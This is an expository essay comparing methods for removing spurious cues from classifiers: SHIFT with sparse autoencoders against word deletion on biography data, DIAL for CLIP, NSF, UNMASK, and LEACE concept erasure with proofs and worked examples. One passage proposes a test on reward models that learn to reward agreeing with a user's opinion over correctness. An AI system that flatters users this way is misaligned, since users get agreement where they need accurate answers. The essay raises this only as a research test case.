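The ten embedding latents recovered 93% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy, and the other 45 recovered 66%. The shares sum to more than 100%, presumably because many later latents carry gender information that came from the same words. Marks and colleagues observe that many of the latents they found in Pythia simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

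Hua then tried a method without SAEs. He deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for retrained SHIFT.

He also trained a probe directly on a different model's embeddings, without using any of its layers. With the gendered words deleted, the probe reached 92.7%, while an oracle trained on balanced data reached 89%. The oracle had better data and still scored almost four points lower, which suggests that differences of this size can be partly chance. The 0.6-point gap between word deletion and SHIFT on Pythia is therefore too small to show which method is better.

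De-Arteaga and colleagues had already tried deleting gendered words when they introduced the dataset, five years before SHIFT. They removed each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". Their classifiers stayed about as accurate overall, and the gaps between how well they recognised women and men in the same occupation shrank but didn't disappear. The gaps still correlated with the share of women in an occupation, at 0.71 to 0.74 depending on the classifier, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletion.

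Biographies contain many hints of gender besides pronouns, so removing a list of gendered words leaves some hints behind. Hua's list was even shorter than the researchers', since he doesn't mention removing first names. His probe still did well, probably because words about nursing and academia are stronger signals than the hints that remained.

### Whether the choice of layer was fair

Hua's best result comes from layer 1, while Marks and colleagues used layer 4. When Hua moved his probe to layer 4, its accuracy fell to 86.5%, nearly seven points below retrained SHIFT and slightly below SHIFT without retraining. Word deletion therefore matches SHIFT only if it is fair to use layer 1 in the comparison.

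Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 because the original probe was most accurate there on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. This rule uses no information about male nurses or female professors. Hua gave no rule for choosing layer 1. If he tried several layers and kept the one that did best on the balanced set, he used labels that are supposed to be unavailable, and his 93.7% is too high.

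A fair way to choose the layer for word deletion is to apply the same rule after deleting the gendered words. Accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies would then mostly measure how well a probe recognises professions, because the easiest cue would be gone. The rule might well pick a different layer than it did for the original texts. Using layer 4 for word deletion applies a setting tuned for a classifier whose input still contained "she" and "he".

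A classifier that only counts words has no layers, so it would avoid the question of which layer to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues used one as their simplest model. Hua's probe on raw embeddings is similar to such a classifier and did nearly as well as his probe at layer 1, although he reports that Pythia's own embeddings worked less well. I take this as moderate evidence that word deletion would perform close to SHIFT if the layer were chosen fairly.

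The Gemma experiment has a similar weakness. Many of Gemma's layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclosed this choice and didn't tune SHIFT on the balanced set's labels. But the improvement would probably have been smaller at a typical layer, where the original probe generalised better.

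### Marks's reply

Marks accepts that word deletion is competitive here, but he thinks the experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended. Ablation could have left enough gender information for the retrained probe to relearn the cue, but it did not leave enough. Whether a method also beats simpler ones is a separate question, and Marks thinks people often underrate its importance.

He considers the defence that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to, but he doubts the part about SHIFT. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail wherever word deletion fails.

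Marks sees the tests that left out the embedding as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, because latents in later layers can also respond to single words. One of these tests used Hua's 45 latents from later layers. Another used Gemma, where the researchers had no SAE for the embedding and retrained SHIFT still reached 95.0%. Marks thinks only tests on other tasks can settle the question, and suggests one that uses Amazon reviews.

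He also points out that SHIFT can expose a cue that nobody has noticed, whereas a person deleting words has to know which words to delete. The experiment didn't test this advantage, because the researchers who judged the latents had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for.

A person can also discover the cue without activations. They could train a classifier on word counts, list the words with the largest weights, and cross out those unrelated to the job. In a set where all the nurses are women, "she" and "her" should be near the top. This procedure has the same steps as SHIFT, with words in place of latents, and would make a stronger baseline than a list written in advance.

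### Where the missing information comes from

The labelled data can't favour the profession rule, so something else in SHIFT must. One reader suspected it was the text the researchers used to interpret the latents. That text came from a large general collection, which probably mentions male nurses and female professors, so the researchers may have seen unlabelled examples of the missing groups.

Marks replied that he strongly expects the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough, because a latent that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in them. Someone with only those biographies couldn't rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but Marks considers this far-fetched. If he is right, the decisive information is the person's knowledge that the labels refer to jobs and that pronouns are irrelevant to them, and a fair comparison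 would give the competing method the same knowledge.

A language model can supply this judgement too. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. Claude saw the texts and words most closely associated with each latent and scored its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Claude's agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss latents that were related to a concept.

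To score an SAE, Karvonen and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

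They also offer a faster version that needs no judge and instead ablates the latents that matter most to a probe trained to predict gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a broader collection of tests for SAEs, uses this version. The faster version solves an easier problem than SHIFT was built for, because it needs labelled examples that separate gender from profession. On the ambiguous set the two labels always match, so a gender probe would be identical to a profession probe. A high score is therefore evidence that an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, but it is little evidence about whether SHIFT works without such labels.

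### How much of the win survives

Recognising professions is a downstream task, so SHIFT meets the first of the four premises behind a claimed win. After the probe was retrained, SHIFT also beat every rival method in its own paper. It beats word deletion by about seven points, but only when word deletion has to use a layer chosen for unedited text. Otherwise the two are level.

Two untested baselines weaken the claim further. The first is to copy each biography, swap "she" and "he", and keep the label. This would fill both empty cells of the first table with artificial male nurses and female professors, without collecting new data. The second is to ask a capable language model to read the biography and name the profession. The prompt would explain what the labels mean, but the person who judges SHIFT's latents already knows that, so this baseline adds a second model but no new knowledge about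 the task. I expect both to do well when a few words are enough to identify the profession.

The controls show that the gain depends on which latents the researchers remove, so it isn't an accident of ablation. But most of it came from ten latents that respond to particular tokens, and there is little evidence that the model's later computation contributed anything a list of words couldn't. SHIFT also took far more work. The researchers trained 19 SAEs for Pythia, each on about 2 billion tokens, and then inspected 67 latents by hand.

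The experiment shows that a person can push a classifier towards the intended rule by reading and removing latents, without any labelled examples that separate the two rules, but it doesn't show that this works better than deleting the words.

### A task that could separate SHIFT from word deletion

A more telling test would use a cue that depends on how parts of a text relate to each other, which deleting a fixed list of words could not remove. Hua suggests trying SHIFT on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Suppose every correct answer in the training data also agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed, and every wrong answer disagrees with it. The reward model could learn to reward either correctness or agreement. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" agrees with one user and contradicts another, so deleting words from the answer would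 not remove the cue. SHIFT might remove it if an SAE had a latent for agreeing with the user.

An engineer who already suspected flattery could delete the user's opinion from every prompt. The people applying each method would therefore have to start without knowing the cue, have the same number of hours, and choose their layer before anyone looked at the balanced data. The comparison would use accuracy on questions where the correct answer contradicts the user.

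SHIFT could fail this test as well. Marks expects human judgement to fail when the wanted and unwanted properties are too similar, as with "true" and "true according to smart humans". Latents for these two properties would be active on nearly the same texts, so the person inspecting them would have no good way to decide which to remove.

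## Removing spurious cues in image models and harder text tasks

Deleting a few pronouns came close to matching SHIFT on the biographies because those words carried most of the information about gender. Engineers can't remove a cue this way when it is the background of a photograph or is spread over thousands of words. Methods that work on a model's activations should be most likely to beat simple baselines on tasks like these.

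### Editing the embeddings of an image model

The CLIP model turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. To classify a photograph by hair colour, a user writes one short prompt for dark hair and one for blonde hair, and picks the prompt whose embedding is closer to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled photographs. The prompts specify the intended task, so labels can't mislead the model as they did with the nurses and professors. But CLIP learned spurious cues from its web training data, and it partly uses facial features to classify hair colour.

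*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) proposes a method called DIAL for removing spurious cues. The user has to name the cue's values, such as "male" and "female", but doesn't label any images.

DIAL edits only images it flags as suspect. To find them, it uses CLIP's own predictions as pseudo-labels and computes a centre for each class from the average embedding of its images, the embedding of the class prompt, or a mixture of the two. An image is suspect if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own, or if most of its nearest neighbours have a different pseudo-label.

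The next step finds the SAE latents associated with the cue. CLIP sorts the images into those that match "a photo of a male" and those that don't, and each latent j gets the score

S_j = (average z_j over matching images − average z_j over the others) × cos(f_j, e)

Here z_j is the latent's value, f_j is its direction and e is the embedding of the prompt. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. DIAL selects latents from the highest score down until their scores add up to at least a fraction α of the total. If the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and α is 0.8, it keeps the first two.

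Finally, DIAL gives more weight to directions that agree with the average of the set, drops the weakest, and computes perpendicular unit vectors Q that span the rest. The edited embedding is

ê′ = ê − λ QQᵀê

where ê is the SAE's reconstruction of the embedding and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. With one direction and λ = 1, this is the ordinary formula for ablating a direction.

DIAL chooses α and λ by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair that comes closest to making the suspect images equally similar to "male" and "female". This search needs no labels, but it doesn't check whether the information about hair colour is preserved.

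A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the cue's name. It deletes one latent at a time, records which deletions change a prediction, and then removes the latents whose deletion does so most often among the suspect images.

### Results on five image benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The CelebA task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious cue is gender. The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the background. FMOW contains satellite images, ISIC contains images of skin lesions, and COVID-19 contains chest X-rays. B/32 and L/14 are versions of CLIP, and L/14 is the larger of the two.

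| Method | Extra resources | CelebA B/32 | CelebA L/14 | Waterbirds B/32 | Waterbirds L/14 | FMOW | ISIC | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | none | 78.9 | 73.4 | 41.4 | 31.9 | 18.1 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GroupPrompt | none | 74.9 | 68.9 | 43.5 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 27.6 |
| Ideal Words | none | 78.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 11.1 | 41.4 | 23.5 |
| Orth-Cali | none | 77.9 | 77.7 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 44.8 |
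| PerceptionCLIP | language model | 76.5 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 54.1 | 12.6 | 41.6 | 48.8 |
| ROBOSHOT | language model | 80.5 | 82.6 | 54.4 | 45.2 | 10.9 | 53.3 | 32.8 |
| TIE* | extra data | 82.6 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| TIE | extra data, cue labels | 82.6 | 84.6 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| DIAL | none | 83.5 | 85.2 | 52.8 | 68.7 | 19.9 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| DIAL+ | none | 83.4 | 85.2 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 19.2 | 65.5 | 48.3 |

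DIAL leads on CelebA and ISIC, and TIE, which shifts image embeddings along directions computed from text prompts, leads everywhere else. TIE uses a cue label for every image, so it is fairer to compare DIAL with the methods that need nothing extra. DIAL beats all of those except on Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP, where Ideal Words and Orth-Cali do better. Ideal Words takes little compute because it only averages the embeddings of prompts that combine each class with each background.

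Some of the margins are tiny. On COVID-19, DIAL scores 48.28% and unedited CLIP scores 44.83%. These scores match 14/29 and 13/29, so the worst group may contain only a few dozen images, and DIAL may classify only one or two more of them correctly.

The Waterbirds result with the larger CLIP is the most impressive, but much of it comes from choosing which images to edit, a step that doesn't use the SAE. Removing the cue from every image raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 51.6%, and editing only the suspect images raised it to 69.2%.

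The choice of SAE also matters a lot. Yalavarthi and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.7% with this design, but 56.0% and 41.5% with two others. On COVID-19, both alternatives did worse than unmodified CLIP.

The experiments omit a simpler baseline that would test whether the SAE is needed. CLIP has already sorted the images by background, so subtracting one group's average embedding from the other's gives a background direction. One could remove that direction from the same suspect images and choose λ the same way. The three baselines that need no extra resources work on the text side, so none of them provides this comparison. DIAL's better results are evidence that editing image embeddings helps, but they don't show that an SAE finds better directions than subtraction does.

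### Spotting exceptions by their distance from the average

The idea for DIAL's selection step comes from NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), a method that doesn't use an SAE. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduced NSF. The method needs class labels but no labels for the spurious cue, and it uses the network's activations without requiring anyone to interpret them.

Suppose a network represents each bird by two numbers, the first for the background and the second for the species. Water birds are at (2, 1) on water and (−2, 1) on land, while land birds are at (2, −1) on water and (−2, −1) on land. If 90% of each species appear on their usual background, the average water bird is at (1.6, 1) and the average land bird is at (−1.6, −1).

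A water bird on land then has a squared distance of 3.6² + 0² = 12.96 from the average of its own class, but only 0.4² + 2² = 4.16 from the average land bird. Its position gives it away as an exception, although nobody has labelled the background. In the simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, this test separates the two kinds of water bird perfectly whenever

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

where ρ is the share of images with the usual background and B is the strength of the cue relative to the species. Here the left side is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If B were 1, it would be 0.8, every bird would lie closer to its own class, and the method would find no exceptions. NSF may therefore miss weaker cues.

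After finding the exceptions, NSF averages the two kinds of water bird with equal weight. The background cancels out, giving (0, 1). NSF then learns to rescale each image's activations so that they move towards the balanced average of its class, and retrains the final classifier on equal numbers of exceptions and ordinary images.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with cue labels as Li and colleagues list them. JTT retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. DFR retrains only the last layer, on data with balanced groups, and GroupDRO trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

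| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 72.6 | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| JTT | none | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| CNC | none | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| AFR | none | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| NSF | none | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
| DFR | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

NSF scored 91.1% on Waterbirds and DIAL scored 68.7%, but these scores don't show which method is better because NSF started from a ResNet-50 trained on labelled bird images, while DIAL started from CLIP with no labels. The same mismatch applies to CelebA, the only other dataset they share. A fair test would run NSF's averaging on CLIP's embeddings, with CLIP's pseudo-labels in place of the real ones.

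### Review sentiment and product category

Some cues in text are also hard to delete. Karvonen and colleagues included Amazon reviews when they tested their automatic version of SHIFT. Marks had suggested this kind of task as a further test. Each review has a rating and a product category. A probe might be trained only on good reviews of one category and bad reviews of another, then tested on all four combinations. Deleting a short list of words like "she", "he" and "Mrs" is no longer enough, because category affects many words. A book review, for example, may mention a plot, an author or a chapter.

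The benchmark's method for choosing which latents to ablate is similar to DIAL's, but it uses a trained probe instead of the prompt's embedding. Karvonen and colleagues used the benchmark to compare three SAE designs at different levels of sparsity and stages of training. *SAEBench* extended the comparison to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the Matryoshka design did best.

These results rank SAEs against each other, so they don't show whether any of them would beat deleting category words, removing a difference of means, or training a classifier on word counts and removing the irrelevant words. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

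Even the ranking of SAEs is doubtful, because scores vary with the random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the seed. With ten latents ablated, the average score was 0.174, so the SAE recovered about a sixth of the possible improvement. Scores from single runs of two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to mean much. With 500 latents ablated, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086.

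Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. With ten latents ablated, the scores of two SAEs fell as training went on. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose with training, but their SAEs saw only about 200 million tokens, so the score may rise early and fall later. On artificial data with known features, when many latents were ablated, the score fell as the SAEs improved. Chanin concludes that nobody should use this test to evaluate SAEs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE can remove a cue, whether or not there is a rival to compare it with.

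### Finding shortcuts from inputs and outputs

SHIFT's remaining advantage was that it might expose a cue nobody had thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such cues without examining activations. It shows GPT-4o unlabelled training examples and asks for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether a comment contains a religious keyword. It then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

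A classifier doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. To test whether it uses a particular one, the researchers have GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, have a second language model check the rewrites, and measure how far the classifier's prediction moves. In a set of sentence pairs, "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second strongly predicted a contradiction, but the researchers found no reliable sign that either classifier used this pattern. The rewrites often remove several patterns together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the pattern being tested.

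The surviving patterns then serve as group labels for a repair method such as DFR. Discovering and checking the patterns uses only inputs and outputs. DFR trains on the activations that feed the last layer, but this is ordinary training and nobody interprets the activations.

On CivilComments, UNMASK started with 1,695 candidate patterns and kept ten. Six of these contained identity words and covered all of the benchmark's eight groups except "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer of BERT, a small language model, on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups. Using LEACE to erase the same patterns from the activations instead raised it to only 65.4%.

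A simpler search for single words statistically associated with a label, filtered by the same tests, did nearly as well, at 68.2%. With a different repair method, plain word statistics beat UNMASK's patterns by 3.4 points.

CivilComments also allows a closer comparison with NSF, because both studies used the same version of BERT, with toxicity labels and no identity labels. NSF reached 79.5%, nearly eight points more than UNMASK, though its average accuracy was lower (87.2% against 91.0%). The comparison is imperfect because NSF learned its rescaling from the validation set, while UNMASK took its groups from the training set.

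UNMASK's rewriting test can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether it should. One of its ten shortcuts on CivilComments is the use of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these changed BERT's predictions more than removing any other pattern, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

### Labels that enter through tuning

A method can do without cue labels in training and still depend on them. Most methods have settings, such as how much of a direction to remove, and someone has to choose them. Suppose a validation set of biographies contains 95% familiar cases and 5% exceptions, such as male nurses, and a researcher tries two settings:

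| Setting | Familiar cases | Exceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 94.75% |

Setting A has the higher average accuracy, but it has kept the bias. To choose B instead, the researcher has to know which cases are the exceptions, and that requires cue labels. If the paper then calls the method label-free because training never used those labels, readers may credit the method with information that came from the validation set.

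DFR gets cue labels only from the validation set, yet it raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 88.3%, almost as high as GroupDRO, which also has cue labels for the training set. Even without cue labels, a validation set can help a method that learns from it, such as NSF, if it contains a larger share of exceptions than the training set, because the exceptions help distinguish the cue from the intended feature. Li and colleagues do avoid one common leak by reporting results for the network from the last round of training instead of picking the best round.

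DIAL's search for α and λ uses no labels, but Yalavarthi and colleagues searched different ranges for different datasets and versions of CLIP. The chosen α runs from 0.1 on ISIC to 0.75 on Waterbirds, and λ from 0.2 to 0.9. If they adjusted the ranges after seeing worst-group accuracy, the method would indirectly depend on labels. Fixing one set of ranges for all datasets beforehand would rule this out.

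Choosing the repair method is also a form of tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava got their best result for BERT on CivilComments by retraining the last layer. That repair didn't help on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the best method trained the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model. The same method came last on CivilComments, at 64.7%. An engineer with UNMASK's patterns but no labelled exceptions would have had no reliable way to choose a repair.

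## Erasing a concept with a proven guarantee

Concept erasure means editing activations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen concept, such as gender, while changing the activations as little as possible. Researchers usually check an edit by training a new classifier to predict the concept. Even if that classifier fails, a different one might succeed. *LEACE* introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, and proved that no linear classifier can predict the concept after the edit.

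### What linear guardedness means

Let X be an activation and let Z be 1 for texts about women and 0 for texts about men. A linear predictor computes a score b + w · X, and a loss ℓ measures how wrong the score is. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss,

min over b, w of E[ℓ(b + w · X, Z)] = min over b of E[ℓ(b, Z)]

where E is the average over the data. The right side is the loss of the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. A loss is convex if the average of the losses at two scores is never below the loss at the average score. Squared error is convex, and so is the logistic loss that trains most probes.

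Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so a linear rule can still beat chance on activations that guard a concept. In the first worked example, removing the gender direction left the four activations with first entries of 1.12 and 1.44 for the women and 0.16 and 2.40 for the men. Those activations guard gender, yet the rule "a first entry above 0.5 means a woman" gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. With thousands of real activations, accuracy usually falls close to chance, as the experiments below show.

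### Why equal averages are the whole condition

Here p is the share of texts about women, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups, and μ is the overall average. The main theorem in *LEACE* is that the activations guard the concept exactly when μ₁ = μ₀. The proof for a concept with two values has three steps.

Equal averages are sufficient. Convexity means that replacing every score in a group by the group's average score can't raise the average loss, so for any b and w

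E[ℓ(b + w · X, Z)] ≥ p ℓ(b + w · μ₁, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(b + w · μ₀, 0)

If μ₁ = μ₀ = μ, both scores on the right equal b + w · μ. The right side is then the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

They are also necessary. Take the logistic loss and start from the best constant guess, which gives every text the probability p of being about a woman. The slope of the average loss as w moves away from zero is

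E[(p − Z) X] = p(μ − μ₁)

If this isn't zero, moving w slightly against the slope lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor. Guardedness therefore requires μ₁ = μ, which implies μ₀ = μ.

The last step restates the condition as a covariance:

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p(μ₁ − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. In the first worked example, the averages were (5, 4) and (2, 0) and p was one half, so the covariance was a quarter of their difference, (3, 4), or (0.75, 1).

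The theorem also holds for concepts with many values, such as parts of speech. It is relevant to fairness too, because if the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average for each group.

An eraser r(x) = Px + b changes the covariance from σ = Cov(X, Z) to Pσ. The edited activations are guarded exactly when Pσ = 0, so P must map the concept's direction to zero. Many matrices do this, and they differ in where the edited activations end up.

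### The LEACE formula

LEACE uses that freedom to change the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average activation. It then multiplies by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This step, called whitening, rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Next, Π keeps only the part that lies along Wσ, the concept's direction after whitening. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

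Whitening transforms the activations so that two directions are uncorrelated exactly when they are perpendicular. An ordinary perpendicular projection then removes no more than necessary. In the original activations, perpendicular directions can be correlated, so removing one also discards information that the other could restore.

For a single concept the formula shortens to the one that *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses:

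r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [σᵀ Σ⁻¹ σ]

*LEACE* proves that, of all affine maps (matrix multiplication plus a constant) that guard the concept, this one changes the activations least in average squared distance. The same map is best for every distance that comes from an inner product, so the user doesn't have to decide how much each direction of the activation matters.

### A two-dimensional example

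Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Only the first covaries with gender. Perhaps the second measures seniority, and the first mixes seniority and gender.

Here σ = (c, 0) for some number c, and the formula gives

r(x₁, x₂) = (0.6 x₂, x₂)

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second. The estimate is safe to keep because the second coordinate has no covariance with gender. The table shows how each step changes the activation (2, 1).

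| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation, with average zero | (2, 1) |
| Whitened | (1.98, 0.40) |
| Part along the concept's whitened direction, (0.95, −0.32) | (1.66, −0.55) |
| Unwhitened | (1.40, 0.00) |
| Subtracted from the activation | (0.60, 1.00) |

The average squared change is

E[(x₁ − 0.6 x₂)²] = 1 − 2(0.6)(0.6) + 0.36 = 0.64

The ordinary formula for ablating a direction gives (0, x₂) instead, with an average squared change of E[x₁²] = 1. Both edits erase gender, but LEACE changes the activations less on average. It can still change individual activations more. For example, the ordinary projection leaves the activation (0, 1) unchanged, while LEACE moves it to (0.6, 1).

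*LEACE* gives an example where the difference is larger. The first coordinate and the concept are each +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Setting the second coordinate to zero causes an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which removes all information about the concept with an average squared change of 1.

### Erasing gender from BERT

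Earlier erasers chose which directions to remove in other ways. INLP, from *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail to predict the concept. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), uses gradient descent to train a projection and a classifier against each other. Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) removes the directions that covary with the concept. For a two-valued concept, SAL is the same as Mean Projection, the method in the first worked example.

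The standard test uses the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. BERT turns each biography into a vector, from which one linear classifier predicts gender and another predicts profession. The next table shows the results from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. The recognition gap is the difference between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the profession classifier identifies correctly, combined over all professions as a root mean square.

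| Model | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as released | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| with INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| with INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| with R-LACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | 0 | 96.89 | 85.12 | 0.123 |
| with R-LACE | 1 | 54.59 | 85.09 | 0.117 |
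| BERT fine-tuned against a linear adversary | 0 | 99.23 | 84.92 | 0.124 |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | – | 53.52 | 30.0 | – |

R-LACE reduced gender prediction to chance by removing one direction, with almost no loss of profession accuracy, while INLP had to remove 100 directions and lowered profession accuracy by seven points.

The adversarial model is the baseline that uses ordinary training. During fine-tuning, a second classifier was trained to predict gender from BERT's vectors, while BERT was trained to make it fail. By the end, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance. But a newly trained classifier predicted gender correctly 99% of the time, so the earlier one's failure didn't show that gender was gone.

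*LEACE* repeated the gender test a year later. LEACE removed one direction and was the only method to reach exactly chance accuracy with a small edit, though R-LACE came close. LEACE was also around a hundred times faster, because it uses only averages and covariances. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the recognition gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. These figures seem to be for a classifier fitted before the erasure, but the paper's wording is ambiguous. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158.

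After the classifier was refitted, erasure had removed about a fifth of the gap. R-LACE removed about a quarter in its own experiment, also after refitting. On the fine-tuned model, the gaps with and without R-LACE differ by less than their standard deviations. A profession classifier can still treat genders unequally when gender can be predicted only at chance accuracy.

Deleting gendered words is the obvious baseline, but neither paper reports results for it. The two methods can be roughly compared by how much each lowers the correlation between an occupation's recognition gap and its share of women. R-LACE lowered this correlation from 0.813 to 0.680 on the released BERT. De-Arteaga and colleagues lowered it by roughly 0.1 by deleting gendered words, but they used other classifiers. R-LACE's advantage on this measure is small, and the difference in classifiers could account for it.

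### Removing parts of speech from every layer

Researchers also use erasure to learn whether a model relies on a concept. In amnesic probing, they erase the concept at one layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The result is informative only if the erasure does little other damage.

*LEACE* ran this test on BERT with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions at a layer, and linear classifiers could still do better than chance. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses grammar. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did mild damage up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

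INLP's extra projections seem to act much like random ones. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compared INLP with Mean Projection on word vectors. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender information, while Mean Projection needed one. INLP did better on several tests of word similarity and biased associations, but Mean Projection caught up when the researchers added random projections to it. Two of Mean Projection's creators worked on a later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which found that Mean Projection and LEACE passed its controls better than INLP and gave very similar results. It recommends trying Mean Projection first because that method needs less computation.

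Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it from what remains. In the astronomy model, researchers erased the direction for an object's spatial extent, but after one attention step a probe could read the property almost as well as before. Concept scrubbing therefore erases the concept at every layer. It starts at the first layer and works forward, because an edit at one layer changes all the activations after it. The procedure fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, computes the next layer from the edited activations, and fits again.

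The test of concept scrubbing used seven language models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families, with about four million tokens for fitting and as many for evaluation. A separate program labelled the parts of speech. As a control, the researchers removed as many directions at every layer as concept scrubbing did, but chose them at random. The table gives the bits a model needs per byte of text, so lower is better.

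| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

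Erasing random directions barely increased the number of bits, while scrubbing parts of speech more than doubled it in every model. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. SAL erases the same information but damaged the models much more, so a researcher using only SAL would have overestimated the effect.

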